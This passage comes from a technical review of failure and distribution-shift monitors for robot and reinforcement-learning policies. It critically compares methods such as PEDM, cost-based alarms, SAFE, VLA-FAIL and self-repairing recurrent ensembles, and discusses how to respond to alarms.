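A monitor with an AUROC of 0.5 can still raise alarms, however. One that raised an alarm at every step would also score 0.5, because its output would be the same before and after onset. Haider and colleagues would have had to count a detector's alarms at a fixed threshold to show that it tolerates harmless changes.

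PEDM's sensitivity does not track harm very closely. It easily detected the severe CartPole disturbances, which barely reduced the reward, and two results for sensor drift point the same way:

- Sensor drift on Acrobot left the average reward at −80, compared with −81 in normal episodes, and PEDM detected it with an AUROC of 1.00.
- Sensor drift on LunarLander cut the reward by 13 per cent, and PEDM scored only 0.74.

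The CartPole result was the best evidence for monitoring the effects of actions. But by the task-driven standard, most alarms in that test would be needless, because the policy handled the disturbance. A defender of PEDM can reply that reward does not measure the remaining safety margin, since a policy already pushing hard against a steady force may have little control force left to counter a gust. Haider and colleagues also gradually increased the force on Reacher's forearm and found that PEDM detected it well while the loss of reward was still small. They regard this as useful early warning.

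### An alarm based on cost

Farid and colleagues define a shift as out of distribution only if it raises the policy's expected cost. The cost of an episode is a number between 0 and 1, for example 0 for a successful grasp and 1 for a failed one. The method has four steps:

1. Train the policy on a sample of environments, and compute an upper bound B on its expected cost in that kind of environment. The bound is the average training cost plus a margin, and it holds with probability 1 − δ. The margin shrinks with more training environments and grows as training moves the policy further from its starting point.
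2. Run the policy for n episodes in the new conditions and compute the average cost C.
3. Calculate Δ = C − B − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)), where the last term allows for bad luck in a small sample.
4. Raise an alarm if Δ is positive. The probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′.

A similar test in the other direction can indicate that the cost has not risen. If neither test succeeds, the method returns "unknown". The guaranteed limit on missed shifts counts only cases where the method wrongly reports that conditions are safe, so a monitor that always returned "unknown" would satisfy it.

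In the grasping experiment, a simulated robot arm learned to pick up mugs, with its failure rate bounded at 0.1 for δ = 0.01. A total false-alarm limit of 5 per cent leaves 0.04 for δ′. The monitor then raises an alarm at six failures in ten attempts, or at 23 in 100. If the failure rate doubled from 10 to 20 per cent, the monitor would typically need about 160 attempts to detect the increase. When Farid and colleagues replaced the mugs with bowls, their method detected the change after four attempts in simulation and three on a real arm. The guarantee applies to a number of attempts chosen in advance, so checking after every grasp would raise the false-alarm rate above 5 per cent.

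They also trained a drone to avoid obstacles and compared their cost-based method with two scores from the policy's output, the highest action probability and the largest raw value behind those probabilities. When the obstacle layout changed but the average cost stayed almost the same, the two output scores flagged 100 and 98.6 per cent of the test sets, while the cost-based method flagged 0.1 per cent. When a shift raised the cost slightly, however, the output scores detected it more often. Neither comparison includes a density, autoencoder or dynamics-model detector, so it is unknown how those would respond to the harmless layout change.

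On the real drone, the cost-based method detected wind of about 5 metres per second from a fan, although the wind is not visible in the depth images the policy receives. Ten flights through narrower gaps did not provide enough evidence for the method to raise an alarm.

The main drawback is that a robot must finish an episode, and perhaps crash, before its cost is known. The method therefore suits a warehouse arm that makes hundreds of low-risk grasps a day, but not a lander on its only descent. Farid and colleagues suggest using predicted costs in future work, which would make the monitor a failure predictor.

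### Failure detectors for robot policies

Researchers have recently tried to predict robot-arm failures during the episode. Xu and colleagues do this using only successful runs. They train a network to transform observations from those runs into Gaussian noise, and their best anomaly score is the squared length of the resulting noise vector. This makes it a density detector in a learned space. They calibrate a time-varying conformal threshold on further successful runs.

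Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. It was about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on a real robot, compared with 50 per cent for chance. These averages use the best of several candidate scores in each setting, so they overstate how well the method would work in practice, where an engineer has to choose one score beforehand. On the real robot in unfamiliar conditions, thresholds set on familiar runs often flagged nearly every run, including the successes. Recalibrating on successes from each new setting helped, but that requires knowing the setting in advance. They add that the flagged successes were often slow or jerky and might deserve to count as failures.

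*SAFE* (2025) instead trains a small network on both successful and failed runs to predict from the policy's internal features whether a run will fail. It monitors vision-language-action models, which are large robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The argument against using novelty to predict failure is that these policies constantly meet new tasks, and a new task is not itself a failure.

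The table gives AUROCs averaged over four combinations of policy and simulated benchmark. They are calculated from each episode's highest score, so they are not comparable with the step-by-step AUROCs of earlier detectors.

| Score | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, step-by-step network | 0.814 | 0.780 |
| SAFE, recurrent network | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | 0.813 | 0.739 |
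| Density score from Xu and colleagues | 0.797 | 0.710 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.803 | 0.675 |

Direct prediction has almost no advantage on familiar tasks and a lead of 0.041 on new ones. Most of that lead comes from one benchmark, where the step-by-step network scored 0.848 and nearest neighbours 0.713. The average lead across the other three combinations is less than 0.01. *SAFE* also used the failed runs to compute the rival scores, which measure how much closer each state was to past failures than to past successes. The table therefore compares two ways of using failure data, and a pure novelty score might do worse.

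*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap between familiar and new tasks. With the OpenVLA policy, Mahalanobis distance had a balanced accuracy of 0.67 on familiar tasks but 0.51 on new ones. Nearest neighbours fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the density score from Xu and colleagues fell from 0.66 to 0.55. A threshold that separates normal from abnormal on one set of tasks evidently does so poorly on another.

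*SAFE* labels every step of a failed run as a failure, even if the robot did everything right until it dropped the object. Park and colleagues train their own detector on failed runs too, but they require only that its highest score in a failed run exceed its highest score in a successful one. They also find the sharpest rise in the score within each failed run and train the detector to give higher scores after it than before. They report a balanced accuracy up to 11.7 per cent better than the strongest rival classifier, with alarms close to when people judged the failure to have begun.

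*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) returns to detection without failure data, but combines a novelty score with a score for inconsistent planning. The first is a Mahalanobis distance on the policy's internal features. The second relies on the way the monitored policies plan a sequence of movements, carry out the beginning, and then plan again, so that consecutive plans overlap. It measures how much the overlapping parts disagree, relative to the distance the plan covers. A disagreement of 1 centimetre therefore counts five times as much in a 2-centimetre movement as in a 10-centimetre one. The monitor raises an alarm when either score crosses its threshold.

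The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, for two policies on three of the real-robot tasks. This area depends on how often the policy fails, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Task and policy | Feature distance | Plan disagreement | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, X-VLA | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Blocks, π0.5 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Drawer, X-VLA | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
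| Drawer, π0.5 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Cups, X-VLA | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Cups, π0.5 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Seligmann and colleagues emphasize that the combination is robust across tasks. In these six rows it avoids either score's worst results, but plan disagreement alone has a slightly higher average (0.82 against 0.80). Feature novelty helps most on the drawer task, but on the blocks it mainly adds needless alarms.

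### From demonstrations to reinforcement learning

These four robot studies monitor policies learned from demonstrations, so their results apply only partly to reinforcement learning. Xu and colleagues can treat failure as unfamiliar because demonstrations normally contain only successes. A reinforcement learner fails thousands of times in training, so a detector fitted only to its later successes may flag a recovery that the learner has practised many times.

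Plan disagreement does not apply to policies that output one action at a time, as most policies in the reinforcement-learning benchmarks do. It is also unclear whether the internal features of a small network with eight inputs are as informative as those of a vision-language-action model, which is trained on very broad data.

In other respects, reinforcement learning makes failure prediction easier. Training in a simulator readily produces failed runs, although they may not resemble failures on the real machine. The task also has a reward, so an engineer can train a network to predict the remaining return and watch for a sudden drop in the prediction. The cost-based test by Farid and colleagues carries over most directly, since it needs only a cost for each episode and a bound on the average cost. If the policy is frozen, an engineer can compute that bound from new clean episodes.

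### What can follow an alarm

Haider and colleagues note that detection alone does not determine how a system should react. Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan the response before deployment, including the immediate action, an assessment of the alert's impact and the steps to fix the cause. Research on detectors often does not cover the response. *FailureSpot* (2026), for example, estimates when in an episode a failure begins but leaves intervention and recovery to future work.

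Stopping is the simplest response to an alarm, and it works for an arm above a table but not for a falling lander, which has no safe way to stop. Handing over to a person requires someone who is available and can take control in time. Some training methods hand over automatically. EnsembleDAgger, for example, gives control to an expert when the ensemble's proposed actions vary too much or differ too much from the expert's. But a robot that has run unattended for a week has no expert nearby, and people are bad at specifying many joint movements at once.

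A fallback controller takes over without waiting for a person, as in the navigation robot and the particle accelerator described earlier. But it has to be independent of whatever failed. For example, a cautious landing program that reads the same broken altimeter may crash just as the policy would.

The response to an alarm also determines how many needless alarms are acceptable. In the example with 1,000 episodes, 30 of the 100 alarms came before a failure. Suppose a failure costs 100 units and the response always prevents it, so that responding to every alarm saves 3,000 units. Slowing down costs 5 units per alarm, or 500 in total. Calling out a technician costs 40 units per alarm, or 4,000 in total, which is more than it saves. The same novelty detector is therefore worth having if the robot slows down but not if a technician is called, which removes part of the disagreement about what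 a monitor is for.

### An ensemble that repairs itself

The remaining option is to let the policy adapt. Lemmel, Wendel Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift*, a preprint from October 2026, do this for sensor faults without an expert, a reward or an alarm:

1. Train several recurrent networks to imitate a good policy, and hide a different random set of sensor readings from each.
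2. At every step, let each network propose an action as a Gaussian, with a mean and a variance.
3. Merge the proposals one at a time. If the merged variance so far is v and the next network's variance is w, the merged mean moves towards that network's mean by a share v/(v + w).
4. Carry out the merged action, and use its mean as a training label for every network. Uncertain networks receive a larger weight in this training.

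Suppose one network doesn't receive the faulty reading and outputs an action of 0.2 with a variance of 0.01. Another does receive it and outputs 1.0 with a variance of 0.09. The affected network's share of the merged action is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, so the merged action is 0.28, whereas a plain average would be 0.6. Training then pulls the affected network towards 0.28.

The method relies on affected networks having a high variance, but this isn't guaranteed. A faulty reading can instead make a network more confident, as in the earlier example of policy entropy. The result also depends on the order in which the networks are merged. Under the published formula, merging networks with equal variances leaves the merged variance unchanged, so each added network gets a weight of one half. With five equally confident networks, the last one accounts for half of the result and the first two for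 a sixteenth each. Lemmel and colleagues acknowledge that the order matters, but they kept it fixed.

In tests on simulated walking robots, a constant error of 0.1 in one joint reading made the four-legged Ant unable to walk. Ensembles whose networks each saw 50 or 70 per cent of the readings returned close to their original performance over 100 episodes, in tests with three random seeds. An ensemble whose networks saw all the readings did not recover, and neither did any ensemble with learning switched off. When a joint reading dropped to zero permanently, recovery was only partial. Under slowly growing sensor noise, HalfCheetah travelled further before collapsing when its ensemble kept learning than when learning was switched off.

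"Real-time" in the title refers to the updates, which happen at every step. Recovery took far longer, and the simulator could reset the Ant after each failed episode. A real robot might damage itself before it relearned to walk. Lemmel and colleagues list untested conditions, including faults in several sensors at once, errors that depend on the robot's own actions, and physical hardware.

Actuator faults would probably defeat this design. Hiding a sensor reading from some networks protects them if that sensor fails, but a weak motor affects the outcome whichever network chose the action. The networks could all agree on a command that no longer works, which would leave them no disagreement to learn from. Continuous learning also complicates monitoring because the policy keeps changing. Clean data recorded before the repair may not describe normal behaviour after it, so an engineer would have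 to recalibrate the monitor's threshold.
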